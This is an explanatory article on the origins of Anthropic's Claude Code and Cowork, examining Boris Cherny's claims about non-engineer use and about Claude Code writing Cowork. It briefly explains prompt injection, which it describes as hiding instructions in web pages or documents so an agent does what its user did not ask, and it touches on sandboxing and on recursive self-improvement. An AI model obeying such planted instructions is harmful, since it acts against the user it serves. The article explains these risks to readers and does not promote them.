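# Boris Cherny on Claude Code Use by Non-Engineers and the Origins of Claude Cowork

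## Claude Code, Cowork and Boris Cherny's three claims

Claude Code is a coding agent that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025. An agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that uses tools to take actions such as running commands or editing files. The engineer Boris Cherny created Claude Code and still leads it. In January 2026 Anthropic released a second agent, Cowork, built on Claude Code for work other than coding.

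Cherny says that people whose job is not software engineering took up Claude Code for tasks that had little to do with software. They are called "non-engineers" below, though some of them, such as data scientists, do write code. In his account, their use suggested a need for agents in knowledge work, which is work that mainly involves producing, handling and passing on information. Anthropic then built Cowork to meet that need, largely with Claude Code. Most of the evidence for this history comes from Cherny and from Anthropic, which sells both products.

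### Cherny and the first Claude Code

Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024. He had studied economics, left college to run a startup, worked for a hedge fund and then been at Meta for five years, where he was a principal engineer. These details come from *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, a May 2026 Platformer interview by Casey Newton, who discloses in it that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

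Cherny's new team, Labs, was a tiny group that tried out odd product ideas. In an interview for Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), he compared it to Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the old American telephone monopoly. Claude Code began there as his side project. He wanted to learn Anthropic's API, which lets other programs send requests to its model, Claude, so he wrote the simplest program he could think of. It ran in a terminal, a window for controlling a computer with typed commands, so that he wouldn't have to design an interface. The first version took him a couple of days. The people sitting near him began using it, then people further away, and within weeks much of the company used it daily.

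Cherny said in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview, that there was no master plan. But he also told Platformer that Anthropic already thought any product it built should be about coding, partly because such a product would help it make better coding models. He said nobody expected the product to run in a terminal.

Anthropic released a public preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) described it that day as a terminal tool for prompting Claude to read and change files and run commands. A *Fortune* article by Beatrice Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, puts the release in February 2024. The year should be 2025, since Cherny joined Anthropic seven months after the earlier date.

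### Why a coding agent can do office work

In the Latent Space interview, Cherny defines Claude Code as Claude in the terminal, where it can run commands and see all the files in the current folder. A language model on its own produces only text, so the program around it treats some of that text as a command, runs the command on the computer and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. This loop continues until the model writes an answer for the user instead of a command.

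For a programmer, the commands change source code and run tests. But the loop doesn't require the files to hold source code, and much office work is also stored in files. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), gives the example of making a spreadsheet of expenses from a pile of screenshots. An agent can list the folder with one command, open the images and read off the dates and amounts. If no existing command will turn those amounts into a spreadsheet, it can write a short program that does, run it, inspect the result and correct it. Sorting and renaming a folder of downloads, another of Anthropic's examples, is simpler because terminals have had commands for moving and renaming files for decades.

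Cherny discovered this ability early, when he asked his prototype what music he was listening to. He had not built a feature for that. The model wrote a short program in AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac applications, and used it to get the answer from his music player. Cherny does not know AppleScript, and he told Platformer that he would not have thought to write code to answer such a question. When he posted about the test to his colleagues, he got two reactions.

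He told the story in a different order in the older Latent Space interview, where he ran the music experiment first and gave the program access to the terminal and the ability to code only afterwards. He has since mentioned that there were a couple of versions of the test, which may explain the difference. The version with the script matters here because the model had no tool for answering an everyday question and made one.

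The method works for any task that can be done with commands and code. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, thought that this "covers almost anything", "provided you know what you're doing with it". Most office workers would not meet that condition, because they have never opened a terminal. Willison had for some time been calling Claude Code a general agent disguised as a developer tool. He thought it needed an interface without the terminal and a name that would not scare non-developers away. Anthropic pitched Cowork in nearly the same terms, giving its tutorial *Cowork, a research preview* the subtitle "Claude Code's power without the terminal".

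### Cowork at launch

Cowork appeared as a new tab in Claude's desktop app, next to the tabs for chat and Claude Code. The user picks a folder where the agent can read, edit and create files, then describes a task. The agent makes a plan and works through it, showing its progress in a side panel. According to Anthropic, it can access only what the user has allowed, and it asks before taking significant actions. The user can add requests or corrections while it works, which Anthropic compared to leaving messages for a coworker.

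Much office work is not in a folder, so for that work Cowork relied on two features that Claude already had. Connectors link Claude to information held in other services. Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, lets Claude see the page the user has open, click links, type and fill out forms. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that the extension uses the user's existing logins, so it can work in web services that have no connector. Anthropic also supplied a first set of skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of work, to improve the documents and presentations that Cowork produces.

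Willison thought little of this was new. As far as he could tell, Cowork was ordinary Claude Code with a less intimidating interface, running in a virtual machine that the user did not have to set up. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that limits what a program running in it can reach. Anthropic called the release a research preview, its label for a product released early, with known gaps, to learn how people use it. The announcement warned about deleted files and about prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document to make an agent do something its user did not ask for.

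### One task from start to finish

Willison tried Cowork on launch day with a folder of unfinished blog posts. He asked it to look at the drafts he had started in the last three months, search his website to check that he had not published them, and suggest the ones closest to being ready.

The agent first used a standard terminal command to search the folder for text, Markdown and web-page files that had changed in the past 90 days, and it found 46 drafts. Willison had asked for drafts started in that period, but this search would also have returned older drafts he had edited recently, even if only to fix a typo. He did not mention the difference, and it may not have affected his results.

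Next the agent read the drafts for their titles and topics. It ran 44 web searches, each restricted to Willison's site, to find out which were already public. Then it replied with a ranked list of three. The first was a long piece of frequently argued questions about language models, which the agent judged to need only a final review. The second was a short piece about timelines of coding sessions. The agent noted that Willison had published something related on 25 December, but that this looked like a different, earlier text. The third was a guide to upgrading plugins for Datasette, Willison's open-source data software.

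The third suggestion was wrong. The upgrade guide was already public in Datasette's own documentation, and Willison had never intended it for his blog. The agent had searched where he told it to and correctly found no such article there, but those searches couldn't show that the text belonged somewhere else. Willison still called the reply good and said it had found exactly what he needed. He could dismiss the bad suggestion at a glance because the drafts were his own, but someone sorting a colleague's folder might have published the guide.

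Willison then asked, for fun, for some animated encouragement to finish the job, and the agent wrote him a small web page with rockets and confetti. It handled both requests with the same loop of commands and code that it uses for programmers. But Willison is a programmer, and he tried Cowork once on one folder, so his trial shows how Cowork works but not how well it serves a non-programmer such as an accountant.

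### Releases since January 2026

Anthropic widened access within days and kept changing the product through the year. The dates below come from its *Release notes* (2026) and updates to the launch announcement. The dates for the merged version on business plans come from its *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) and its help page *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*.

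| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | Research preview on macOS for the Max plan ($100 or $200 a month) |
| 16 January | Pro plan ($20 a month) |
| 23 January | Team and Enterprise plans |
| 10 February | Windows |
| 9 April | General availability on macOS and Windows |
| 7 July | Web and mobile in beta, Max plan first |
| 16 September | Merger with Claude's chat, in stages, for Pro and Max |
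| 23 October | Merged version for Enterprise plans |
| 1 December | Merged version on by default for Team plans, unless the owner opts out |
| 1 February 2027 | Planned end of separate chat and Cowork on Team plans |

The July and September changes altered what Cowork is. At first it ran on the user's computer and stopped when the user closed the laptop. The July release, which Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, let sessions run on Anthropic's machines and continue even when none of the user's devices were online. The desktop app remained the full version because it alone let the agent also use local files and the local browser.

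Since the September merger, which Anthropic announced as *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, users no longer choose between the two products. Every conversation begins as a chat, and Claude continues it in the cloud when a task needs code or files. Claude Code stayed separate "for now", according to *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026). The merger makes users harder to count, because people previously had to choose to open Cowork but can now trigger the same features by asking for a slide deck in a chat.

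### The three claims

Cherny's history contains three separate claims, and each could be true without the others.

1. *Non-engineers took up Claude Code unprompted.* This is a claim about who used the product, and Anthropic's launch announcement supports it less than a quick reading suggests. Anthropic wrote there that it had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, and that they did so and then "quickly began using it for almost everything else". The people in that sentence are developers. A programmer who files taxes with Claude Code shows that the tool is versatile, which is a different matter from an accountant opening a terminal.

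2. *This use pointed to a general agent for knowledge work.* Here the claim is about Anthropic's reasons. Cherny told Nolan that it was "just kind of obvious that Cowork is the next step", and Anthropic wrote that the unexpected uses prompted it to build the product. The same article by Nolan also contains a rival explanation. By Cherny's account there, Anthropic's plan was to develop strong coding abilities first, test them with technical customers and then extend them to a broader audience. A company with that plan might have built something like Cowork whatever its sales staff were doing with Claude Code.

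3. *Claude Code wrote Cowork.* Cherny has put this in two strengths. In January 2026 he told Nolan that his team had built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely using Claude Code. In May he told Platformer that Claude Code had for over six months been "100% written by Claude Code", and that this was true of Cowork too. A share of the code is also not a share of the work. By Cherny's own estimate, typing code used to fill perhaps half of his day, and the rest went on talking to users, planning and debugging.

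## Reports of non-engineers using Claude Code, and what Cherny concluded

Cherny says he was surprised in May 2025, three months after Claude Code's public release, when he walked into the office and saw it open on the computer of Brandon, a data scientist who sat next to the Claude Code team. He asked whether Brandon was trying it out, and Brandon answered that it was doing his work. Brandon had figured out how to use a terminal and installed the software that Claude Code needed. The agent was writing his database queries in SQL and analysing the results.

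Cherny tells this story in *Boris Cherny (Creator of Claude Code) On How His Career Grew*, a developing.dev interview apparently recorded in autumn 2025. He gave the month in *Head of Claude Code*, a February 2026 podcast episode from Lenny's Newsletter. He said that by the autumn, every data scientist near him was running several copies of Claude Code at once.

Data scientists are a mild case of non-engineers using Claude Code, because they routinely write SQL code to query databases. Using a terminal was the new step for Brandon. The reports from finance, sales, marketing and legal staff matter more for Cherny's argument.

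### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed reports are in *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, which Anthropic compiled in 2025 from interviews with its own "power users". Six of its ten chapters cover engineering teams, and one covers data scientists and machine-learning engineers. The other three cover growth marketing, product design and legal.

The finance example comes from the data infrastructure team, which organises Anthropic's business data, as finance has no chapter of its own. The team showed finance staff how to write a plain text file listing the steps of a routine data task, such as querying a dashboard, running certain queries and producing an Excel file. Staff loaded the file into Claude Code, which carried out the steps and asked for missing details such as dates. The team said this worked for people with no coding experience.

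This report is the closest to what Cowork later offered, because the employee described an office task in ordinary words and got a document back. But colleagues prompted the finance staff to use the tool and taught them the method, and the same colleagues report that it worked. Anthropic does not say how many people used the method or how often it produced errors.

Growth marketing was a "non-technical team of one", a marketer who gave Claude Code a file of hundreds of existing ads with their performance figures. The agent identified the weak ones and wrote replacements, using one helper agent for headlines of up to 30 characters and another for descriptions of up to 90. Writing ad copy took 15 minutes instead of two hours. The marketer also made a plugin for the design program Figma that produces up to 100 versions of an image by swapping the text. Anthropic reports a tenfold increase in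 creative output, meaning the number of ads the marketer could make and test, but does not report whether the ads led to more sales.

The lawyers began by experimenting, partly to learn about Anthropic's products. In one hour they built an app that suggests replies and speaks them aloud for relatives who have difficulty speaking. They also made a prototype that directs colleagues to the right lawyer, and managers built tools to track which products still needed legal review.

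Product designers used Claude Code to change typefaces, colours and spacing directly in the code, instead of writing instructions for engineers as they had before. When they had to remove the words "research preview" from an entire product, they needed two 30-minute calls instead of a week of coordination. They found the setup hard for non-developers and advised other designers to get an engineer's help with it.

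The designers, the lawyers, and the marketer with the Figma plugin were all making software. That is impressive for people who don't program, but it is weaker evidence for Cowork than the finance case, because Cowork's users want a finished spreadsheet or report and may never want an app.

In the developing.dev interview, Cherny said that half of Anthropic's sales team used Claude Code, connected to the customer database Salesforce and other sources. He told WIRED in January 2026 that half the team used it every week. That is a large share for a group with little reason to open a terminal. But he did not tell developing.dev what tasks the sales staff gave it, or how much of their work it did.

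### Outside Anthropic

In an X post explaining Cowork's origin, reproduced in gu-log's *Claude Code Went from Writing Python to Baking Pizza* (2026), Cherny listed things people had done with Claude Code since its launch: researching holidays, making slide decks, cleaning up email, cancelling subscriptions, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive, monitoring plants and controlling an oven. In the Lenny's Newsletter episode, he specified that the plants were tomatoes and mentioned someone who was analysing their own genome. He told Platformer that one person had installed a terminal just to do tax returns, and that such uses prompted the work on Cowork.

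Cherny's list is poor evidence of who was doing these things, because he gives no names or occupations. A programmer might also recover photos from a broken drive by typing commands. Nolan writes that users without any programming background had booked theatre tickets, filed taxes and monitored tomato plants, but she doesn't identify them either.

Some reports concern whole companies. The media company Every, which interviewed Cherny for its podcast in October 2025, wrote that its non-technical staff "confidently use the terminal". Nolan reported that Microsoft, which sells a rival coding assistant, was encouraging even non-developers to use Claude Code. The delivery company DoorDash uses Claude Code company-wide, according to Anthropic's *Office Hours with Boris Cherny*. But a company-wide rollout is weaker evidence of unprompted demand than Brandon's case, since staff may use a tool mainly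 because their employer wants them to.

The only named people outside Anthropic come from the hackathons, in which participants had a week to build something with Claude Code. Cherny told Platformer that the winners of the hackathon for Opus 4.7, a version of Claude, were largely not professional engineers. He mentioned an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter, and said the earlier hackathon for Opus 4.6 had gone the same way. The backgrounds below come from Anthropic's *Meet the winners of our Built with Opus 4.6 Claude Code hackathon* (2026) and *Meet the winners of the Built with Opus 4.7 Claude Code hackathon* (2026).

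| Contest | Winner's background | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Personal injury lawyer | Help with rejected building permits |
| Opus 4.6 | Software engineer | Visual programming tool for children |
| Opus 4.6 | Cardiologist with 20 years of building healthcare software | Explanations for patients after an appointment |
| Opus 4.6 | Roads specialist at a Ugandan ministry | Appraisal of road projects from dashcam footage |
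| Opus 4.6 | Electronic musician | Virtual bandmate that plays along live |
| Opus 4.7 | Physician turned software engineer | Simulated patients for junior doctors |
| Opus 4.7 | Electronics repairer who had created software for repair shops | Fault-finding on circuit boards |
| Opus 4.7 | Computer science teacher | Code editor that makes students plan first |
| Opus 4.7 | Web developer | Virtual puppet theatre |
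| Opus 4.7 | Carpenter's son with no programming experience | Diagnosis of home repairs |
| Opus 4.7 | Industrial-software engineer and an engineering student | Monitoring of factory machines |

Cherny's description fits the Opus 4.7 winners only loosely. The doctor he described had become a software engineer, and the electrician had already created a software platform. Three of the seven people who shared the six prizes were professional developers, and a fourth taught computer science.

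The carpenter he mentions is a much better example. Benjamin Torralbo, a 20-year-old from Chiloé in Chile, learned the trade beside his father and had never programmed. He interviewed his father for hours and turned the answers into a file of diagnostic rules, prices, local woods and common mistakes. He also had his father record the right answers for 12 real cases and scored the app against them. Adding the file raised the app's score from 74% to 81%. The lawyer Mike Brown, from the earlier contest, is nearly as good an example, since he says he won without writing or reading any code.

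Both men won highly selective contests. More than 13,000 people applied for the 500 places in the first, according to SHACK15, the San Francisco venue that hosted the final, and participants built 227 projects. Anthropic then profiled five winners, whom judges from its Claude team had chosen. All the winners in both contests built software, as the rules more or less required. Torralbo's case shows that a non-programmer can make a working app with Claude Code, but he was not using it to do office work.

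### Cherny's reasoning

Cherny has not set out his full argument for Cowork in one place, but most of it can be pieced together from his interviews. It starts from what he calls latent demand, a need revealed when people use a product for something it was not designed to do. He told developing.dev that this is "the single most important principle in product". He thinks a company should make a product that users can adapt a little, watch how they adapt it, and build the next product around those uses.

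Cherny's model is Facebook Marketplace. Facebook had not designed its Groups for trade, but Cherny says 40% of the posts in them were about buying and selling. The company made special trading groups and later a separate marketplace. He says Facebook Dating had a similar origin, because about 60% of profile views were of people of the opposite sex who were not the viewer's friends. Cherny concludes that a company can never get people to do something they don't yet do, but can make it easier for them to do what they already want to do.

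People like Brandon and the person with the tax returns were Claude Code's equivalent of those buyers and sellers. They had to take more trouble than the traders on Facebook, who only had to write a post. Non-engineers had to install one program just to run another, and they had to work in a terminal, which is unfamiliar and easy to get wrong. Cherny argued in the Lenny's Newsletter episode that when people go to such lengths to misuse a product, its maker should build one for them.

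He then applied the same idea to the model. Many developers treated a language model as one component of an application and fixed in advance what it would do. Cherny's team instead gave Claude a goal and some tools, and let it decide which tools to use and in what order. A product for office workers built this way wouldn't need a separate procedure for every kind of office task.

Anthropic had long expected its models to become good at coding, then at using tools, and then at computer use, which means operating ordinary programs as a person does. Cherny described this sequence in the same episode as part of how the company thinks about building safe AI. On this view, a data scientist using a coding agent was an early sign of a stage Anthropic already expected. This fits the plan he described to Nolan, so the users may have influenced only when Anthropic built Cowork and what it looked like.

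Willison, writing from outside the company, saw Claude Code as a general agent in disguise. He based this view on what the tool could do, not on a count of its users. Fortune (2026) noted the day after Cowork's launch that many people had already made much the same point. This is independent support for the claim that one agent could handle both code and office work, but it doesn't show that office workers wanted one.

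Willison also thought it was unfair for Anthropic to ask Cowork users who don't program to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Removing the terminal makes the agent easier to start, but it doesn't give users a programmer's sense of when something has gone wrong.

### How far the cases go

The comparison with Marketplace is weaker than it looks. Facebook had measured the trade on its site, which made up 40% of all posts. For Claude Code, Cherny says only that a lot of people were using it for other things. The sales figure is a proportion, but it covers only one team at the company that makes the product. He gives no number for the non-engineers who tried Claude Code and gave up, and they are hard to notice because someone who fails to install a terminal program usually just closes the window.

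Non-engineers probably had many failures, because even specialists did. One of Anthropic's engineering teams reported in the 2025 document that Claude Code succeeded on the first attempt about one-third of the time. The data science chapter describes saving your work, letting the agent run for 30 minutes, then accepting the result or starting again, and compares this to a slot machine. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to Claude today. But they are relevant to the successes in finance and marketing, which come from the same document and generation of models, and Anthropic gives no failure rate for those teams.

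Anthropic's office staff also have advantages that an accountant at an ordinary firm lacks. Cherny said in the Lenny's Newsletter episode that the company screens for technical people, and he told developing.dev that its product managers, data scientists and user researchers all code. Brandon sat beside the team that made Claude Code, and engineers set it up for the designers.

This especially weakens the argument based on the terminal. People who used Claude Code despite the terminal must have wanted the agent, but they also had to be able to use a terminal. Their persistence can't show how many people had the same need without that skill, or how well those people would manage if they didn't have to use a terminal.

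Cherny could fairly reply that latent demand only has to show that a product is worth trying. A few people doing their taxes in a terminal are reason enough for an experiment that took about a week and a half to build, and a proper survey might have taken longer. It also matters little for this purpose that the cases are selected, since even one real success shows that the task can be done. Cherny told Platformer that he is "often wrong" and that good products come from trying things and listening to users.

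But in the same interview, Cherny also took the person with the tax returns as a sign that people "clearly want this", and he called Cowork useful for "everything that isn't engineering", including accounting, finance and law. The early reports don't support a conclusion that broad. They describe a few office tasks that went well, mostly at one unusual company, and more cases of non-engineers making software.

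Success with code might not carry over to other work. The Claude Code team advises users to have the agent run tests on its own work so that it can catch its mistakes and continue longer without help. A contract or a budget forecast usually has no such test, so someone who knows what to look for has to read it. In May 2026, Cherny said that making Cowork work really well for people who aren't engineers was still the task for the next few months. He said this was new to his team because most of them work on coding and "we just build for ourselves".

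## How Cowork was built and how much of it Claude Code wrote

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026, and its makers said almost immediately that Claude Code had written it. Nearly everything known about the work comes from two of them, Cherny and Felix Rieseberg, who leads engineering for Cowork and earlier helped build Slack's desktop app.

### What they said, and when

Cherny said on X how much of Cowork Claude Code wrote, but reports quote him differently. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Claude Code Coded Claude Cowork* quotes him as saying "All of it", and Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* also has "all". A Business Insider article, available as Business News Orange County's *Anthropic says its buzzy new Claude Cowork tool was mostly built by AI* (2026), quotes him as saying "pretty much all", and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks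 using Claude Code* also has this weaker version.

Rieseberg posted on X at launch and gave longer accounts that spring in two podcast interviews, Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer* and an episode of The MAD Podcast with the investor Matt Turck. The Transcript Desk published a transcript of the MAD episode in *Anthropic Just Changed Software Again*.

| Date (2026) | Speaker | Claude Code's share | Time taken |
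|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 12–13 January | Cherny, on X | "All of it"; "pretty much all" | Not given |
| Launch, 12–13 January | Rieseberg, on X and a livestream | "@claudeai wrote Cowork" | "The last week and a half" |
| 13 and 24 January | Cherny, as paraphrased in Fortune | Built "largely" with Claude Code | About a week and a half |
| March | Rieseberg, to Latent Space | Not given | Ten days, but many parts already existed |
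| Spring | Rieseberg, in The Transcript Desk | Not given | Ten days, with the same caveat |
| May | Cherny, to Platformer | "100%" | Not given |

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Fortune's word "largely" describes how the team built Cowork, which includes deciding what to make, so Claude Code could still have written every line of the code. But when Turck asked Rieseberg directly whether Claude Code had built Cowork entirely, Rieseberg talked about the ten days and the earlier work and didn't say how much Claude Code had built.

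The ten days are counted from a meeting where Rieseberg's team agreed it should probably release something and asked what to release. Cherny had told him to ship, "probably" by Friday. Rieseberg negotiated for the following Monday so he would have the weekend, and Cowork came out on a Monday.

### Writing, deciding and checking

The headline "AI built it" combines four separate questions: who wrote the code, who decided what to build, who checked it, and how much already existed.

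The claim that Claude wrote the code is the best supported part of the account. Rieseberg wrote on X that each developer managed between three and eight copies of Claude, which added features, fixed bugs or looked into possible solutions. In the podcast episode *The design process is dead. Here’s what’s replacing it* (2026), Jenny Wen, who leads Cowork's design, independently described engineers running "seven Claudes". She also polishes features in the code herself after an engineer has made a first version.

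Even so, "all" can only mean the code that the team added. Cowork also contains a copy of Linux and Claude Code itself, and by Cherny's dating, Claude Code has written all of its own code only since about November 2025. Cowork's suitability for office work also depends partly on written instructions. Rieseberg told Latent Space that most of the adjustments are in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's request. It tells Claude to plan more and ask the user more questions, because office tasks tend to be longer and vaguer than coding tasks.

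People made the main decisions. Rieseberg's developers met in person to decide on the product and its basic architecture, which he told Axios took more of their time than writing code. For example, they chose to run the agent on the user's computer rather than in the cloud. Rieseberg had also imagined giving Claude its own mouse cursor, but the idea failed because operating systems are designed for only one user acting at a time.

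Anthropic makes such choices differently now that code takes little effort to produce. A product manager used to interview customers and write a specification before anyone built anything. Rieseberg says his team now builds all the candidates and picks the best, and that Anthropic has about a hundred application prototypes in-house. He thinks the bottleneck is now choosing between people's competing ideas, because humans still do most of that work.

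The share of code Claude wrote is a poor measure of how much guidance the developers gave. A developer can ask Claude for a feature in one sentence or specify it over several pages, and Claude writes 100% of the code either way. The Algorithmic Bridge makes a similar point and suggests that even Anthropic's developers may not know how much they contributed.

There is much less evidence about how Cowork's code was checked. According to the show notes for Lenny's Newsletter's *How the engineer behind Claude Cowork actually uses Claude*, Rieseberg "never reads the code Claude writes" and judges it purely on output. The episode is about his personal projects, such as a 3D model of his new house and a $20 gadget with a button for approving Claude's actions. It doesn't show how his team reviewed Cowork, where the same practice would be alarming because the product has access to customers' files.

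Rieseberg has said that his team tests Cowork by giving it typical tasks from finance or legal offices and measuring how the resulting files and replies change when the developers alter its instructions or tools. He also said he uses Cowork to go through crash reports. It separates the bugs that look fixable from faults in the operating system, writes a prompt for each fixable bug and starts a Claude Code session to repair it. He was already using Cowork for this kind of work in its first week of development.

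Both checks test what the software does, so they are good at finding a bad spreadsheet or a crash. A careful reader of the code might notice a security hole that nobody has triggered yet, but these checks could easily miss it.

The first release was unfinished. Rieseberg called it a "very early Alpha" with many rough edges, and Cherny called it "early and raw" in a post quoted by VentureBeat. Dan Shipper, the head of Every, complained to Axios that he could work in only one folder at a time and that the interface was a little confusing, which are normal complaints about a preview, whether or not AI wrote the code.

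### What existed before the ten days

Rieseberg told Latent Space in March 2026 that Anthropic had been making prototypes of agents for non-programmers for "easily a year and a half". That dates the first prototypes to about September 2024, the month Cherny joined the company. Rieseberg said Cowork came from picking the right pieces out of those prototypes.

One of them looked a lot like Cowork. A colleague whom Rieseberg calls Barry built it inside Claude's desktop app for people who didn't want to write code. The obvious first use was data analysis, so the prototype needed access to Anthropic's data warehouse. The team wrote Claude a short text file with the warehouse's address and instructions for querying it, instead of programming a special connection. This worked so well that they tried it for other tasks, and the method grew into the skills that Cowork later used.

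The desktop app also existed before Cowork. Two members of Cherny's Labs team had built it, according to Platformer, and it already had a Claude Code tab. Willison found Cowork's tab very similar to the Claude Code one.

Claude Code supplied the agent itself. Rieseberg says his team never considered rebuilding it and started from the idea that Cowork "should be Claude Code". He wants people to remember all this when they mention the ten days, and compares building Cowork to making a website with React, a free library of ready-made interface code. The developer has still made the website, but the time they took doesn't include making React.

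### The virtual machine and the ten-day figure

The team added a graphical interface for people who don't use a terminal, and a virtual machine that came with the app. Willison noticed the virtual machine from an odd file path on his screen. He had Claude Code take the desktop app apart, and it found that Cowork downloaded a custom Linux system and started it with Apple's Virtualization Framework, the part of macOS that runs virtual machines. A report dated the next day, *Linux Container Environment Report* (2026), which he posted under the username simonw, identifies the system as Ubuntu 22.04, a common version of Linux.

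Rieseberg gave three reasons for this design in a Hacker News comment signed "Felix from Anthropic". Claude needs a computer it can set up freely without disturbing the user's. The virtual machine also puts firm limits on what Claude can reach. Finally, it spares users from approving every command, since most of them cannot judge the commands and even experts get tired of approving them.

The first reason matters because an ordinary office laptop probably doesn't have Python, a programming language Claude often uses, and the employer may not let staff install anything. Inside the virtual machine, Claude can install Python itself. Rieseberg says he doesn't want to ask a lawyer, for example, for permission to install Homebrew, a tool programmers use to add software to a Mac.

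Apple had already done much of the difficult work. One of the Latent Space hosts had looked at code for using Apple's framework and was surprised at how little there was. Rieseberg agreed that the code starts out simple, but said it grows as developers handle unusual cases on customers' computers. Some of that work came after the ten days. The Windows version, which relies on Microsoft's equivalent, followed in February. In March his team was writing new networking software, partly for companies that inspect their staff's internet traffic.

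Hacker News users reported other unusual cases. One clicked on Cowork by accident and found a huge virtual machine file on his disk a week later. Another couldn't start Cowork because his Mac was itself a virtual machine, and the only explanation he got was a cryptic error message. The poor message is a flaw in the software, but the big file results mainly from people's decision to include a virtual machine.

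Willison thought Cowork was mostly Claude Code with a friendlier interface. If so, the ten-day figure is the time it took to package an existing agent for new users. Developing the agent had taken more than a year. The Decoder also thought Rieseberg was probably referring mainly to the interface. That is a little too narrow, because setting up a virtual machine on customers' computers isn't interface work.

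A week and a half is still very quick for a new product from a large company. But nobody has estimated how long the same team would have needed to write those parts by hand, so we can't tell from that figure how much time Claude Code saved. Rieseberg told Turck that nothing about building Cowork had been particularly hard. He thought the timing would be the hardest thing to repeat, since so many people already wanted such a tool.

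### "Coding is solved"

Cherny said in May that Claude Code still wrote 100% of Cowork. This is in one way a stronger claim than his January posts made, because a prototype from a ten-day sprint is a fairly easy case. By May the team had maintained and extended a product with paying customers for four months, and software usually gets harder to change as it grows.

At launch, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. A later Anthropic help page describes a version in which the agent ran directly on the user's computer, and only its commands and the programs it wrote ran in the virtual machine. Cowork then moved to the cloud, which is now the default, according to a newer Anthropic help page.

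In the same interview, Cherny told Platformer that people take the phrase "coding is solved" out of context, and that he means the kinds of coding he does himself. Lenny's Newsletter had titled its February episode with him "What happens after coding is solved". Claude Code is fairly new, and he called Anthropic's desktop and mobile apps "small, simple codebases". He said the model still made mistakes in the very large and complicated codebases of some customers, such as NASA.

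Cowork was part of that desktop app, so by Cherny's own description it was one of the easy cases. The Algorithmic Bridge likewise calls it a "home game" because the engineers knew their tools and Claude may be especially suited to working on Anthropic's software. Claude Code's success with Cowork was therefore weak evidence about what it could do in an old banking system that nobody fully understands.

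### Was this recursive improvement?

In its coverage of the launch, VentureBeat wrote of a "recursive loop where AI builds AI". It quoted Simon Smith, an executive at Klick Health, who asked on X whether everyone could agree that "we're in at least somewhat of a recursive improvement loop".

For Cowork, Claude Code wrote an interface and the software around a virtual machine. This gave Anthropic a product for new customers but did not make the underlying model, Opus 4.5, any better at coding. Building Cowork therefore differed from recursive self-improvement as the term is used in debates about AI risk, where a system makes itself more capable and then uses the added capability to improve itself further. Each round of that process could be faster than the last, and people might lose the ability to predict or control the result.

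Claude Code, which writes its own code, would have been a better example for Smith. A change that helps it find bugs, for example, can help it make the next change, even if the model stays the same. Cowork, which Claude wrote, may also indirectly help improve later Claude models. Rieseberg told Latent Space that Anthropic uses the tests on office tasks in training its models, and trains them on Cowork "a little bit". People still choose the tasks and run the training, and Rieseberg didn't say how much this had improved any model.

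Anthropic has reasons to like the story, which advertises Claude Code and fits a forecast by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. Ten months after that forecast, Cherny reported that AI had written all the code for one product, Cowork. None of this makes his report false, but it is a reason to want records of how the code was written, not only recollections.

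### The missing records

Anthropic does not appear to have published such records. The most useful would be the commit history, a dated log of every change to the code. It would show how much of Cowork came from the earlier prototypes, how much the team added in January and how much it soon had to rewrite. It wouldn't settle how much of the thinking was Claude's, because it would contain the finished changes but not necessarily the instructions behind them.

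Neither Cherny nor Rieseberg says in these interviews how many people worked on the first version or for how many hours. Building it in ten days would be a very different achievement for four developers than for twenty, especially if each ran up to eight copies of Claude through the weekend.

Defect rates are also missing. Anthropic collects crash reports, so it could count at least the failures users ran into and compare them with failures in the parts of the desktop app that people wrote by hand.

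## What the use of Cowork since January 2026 shows

In January 2026, after Cowork came out, Cherny wrote on X that Claude Code wrote 100% of his code and that most of the software industry would reach similar figures in the coming months. "We will then start seeing similar stats for non-coding computer work also," he added, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026). In February he told Lenny's Newsletter that agents would spread first to roles close to engineering, such as product management, design and data science, and then to almost any work people do on a computer.

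The third forecast was about how long Cowork can work alone. Cherny told Platformer in May that a year and a half earlier, Claude Code could run for perhaps 30 seconds before going wrong. He said he now had hundreds or even thousands of agents running every night, for 5, 10 or 20 hours, and he expected the same of Cowork.

The January forecast is the boldest and the hardest to check. Cherny set no date for office work, and it isn't clear what "similar stats" would mean there. A company can count the lines of code an agent wrote, but there is no such count for budgets or hiring decisions. The coding figure was also uncertain. Cherny wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, but a company spokesperson told Nolan it was 70% to 90%, and about 90% for Claude Code itself. Cherny later said that Claude Code was writing all of its own code at that time.

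Cherny's own example of a long Cowork task was a trip for which it booked eight flights and five hotels in a couple of hours. Its only mistake was choosing a hotel that cost about $5,000 a night, which Cherny noticed and told it to rebook. Many office mistakes are harder to see. For example, an agent could copy a wrong figure into a forecast in its first hour and build on it for the next nineteen hours.

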